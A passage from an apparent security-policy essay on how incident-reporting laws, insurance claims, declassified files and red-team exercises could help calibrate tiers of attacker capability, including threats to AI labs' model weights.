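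Laws that require companies to report incidents would produce many more cases, and much sooner, but victims usually know little about their attackers. The US stock market regulator's 2023 rule, for example, requires listed companies to disclose the nature, scope, timing and impact of an attack, but not the attacker's resources. Reports would be more useful if companies had to state how the attackers got in, how long they stayed, how many previously unknown flaws they used and whether an insider helped, and if they also had to report serious attempts that failed.

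An incident database would also need to update its early reports, because many of them understate the incident. Fireworks' second incident began on 23 October. According to Greig, the software company Notion, a Fireworks customer, heard about the breaches on 2 November but learned only on 6 November that the attackers might have reached customer data.

Unlike the other sources, insurers have a record of the companies that were not successfully attacked. If an insurer covers 2,000 companies with a certain protection and 20 of them make a claim in a year, it can compare that 1 percent rate with the rate for similar companies without the protection. This measures defences better than it measures attackers, because a claim doesn't show the attacker's budget. Insurers also see mainly attacks that cost the victim money straight away. A company gets a large bill when criminals hijack its AI access,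 but a laboratory may never notice that a spy has copied its weights. Many policies also exclude acts of war and some attacks by states.

| Source | Attackers' resources | Failed attacks | Tiers it could help calibrate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red teams | Known exactly | Included | OC1 and OC2; OC3 roughly |
| Declassified files | Sometimes known | Sometimes included | OC4 and OC5, many years late |
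| Incident reports | Mostly guesswork | Only if the law covers them | OC2 and OC3; OC4 when victims notice |
| Insurance claims | Unknown | Visible only as companies without claims | OC1 to OC3, indirectly |

Red teams could also make incident reports more useful. An organiser could give several teams different budgets, let them attack companies that had agreed to take part, and pass the evidence to investigators who didn't know which team was which. The investigators would estimate each team's size, budget and time, and the organiser would compare their estimates with the real figures. If the investigators regularly mistook OC2 teams for OC3 teams, readers would know to put less trust in the tier that investigators assign to a real attack.
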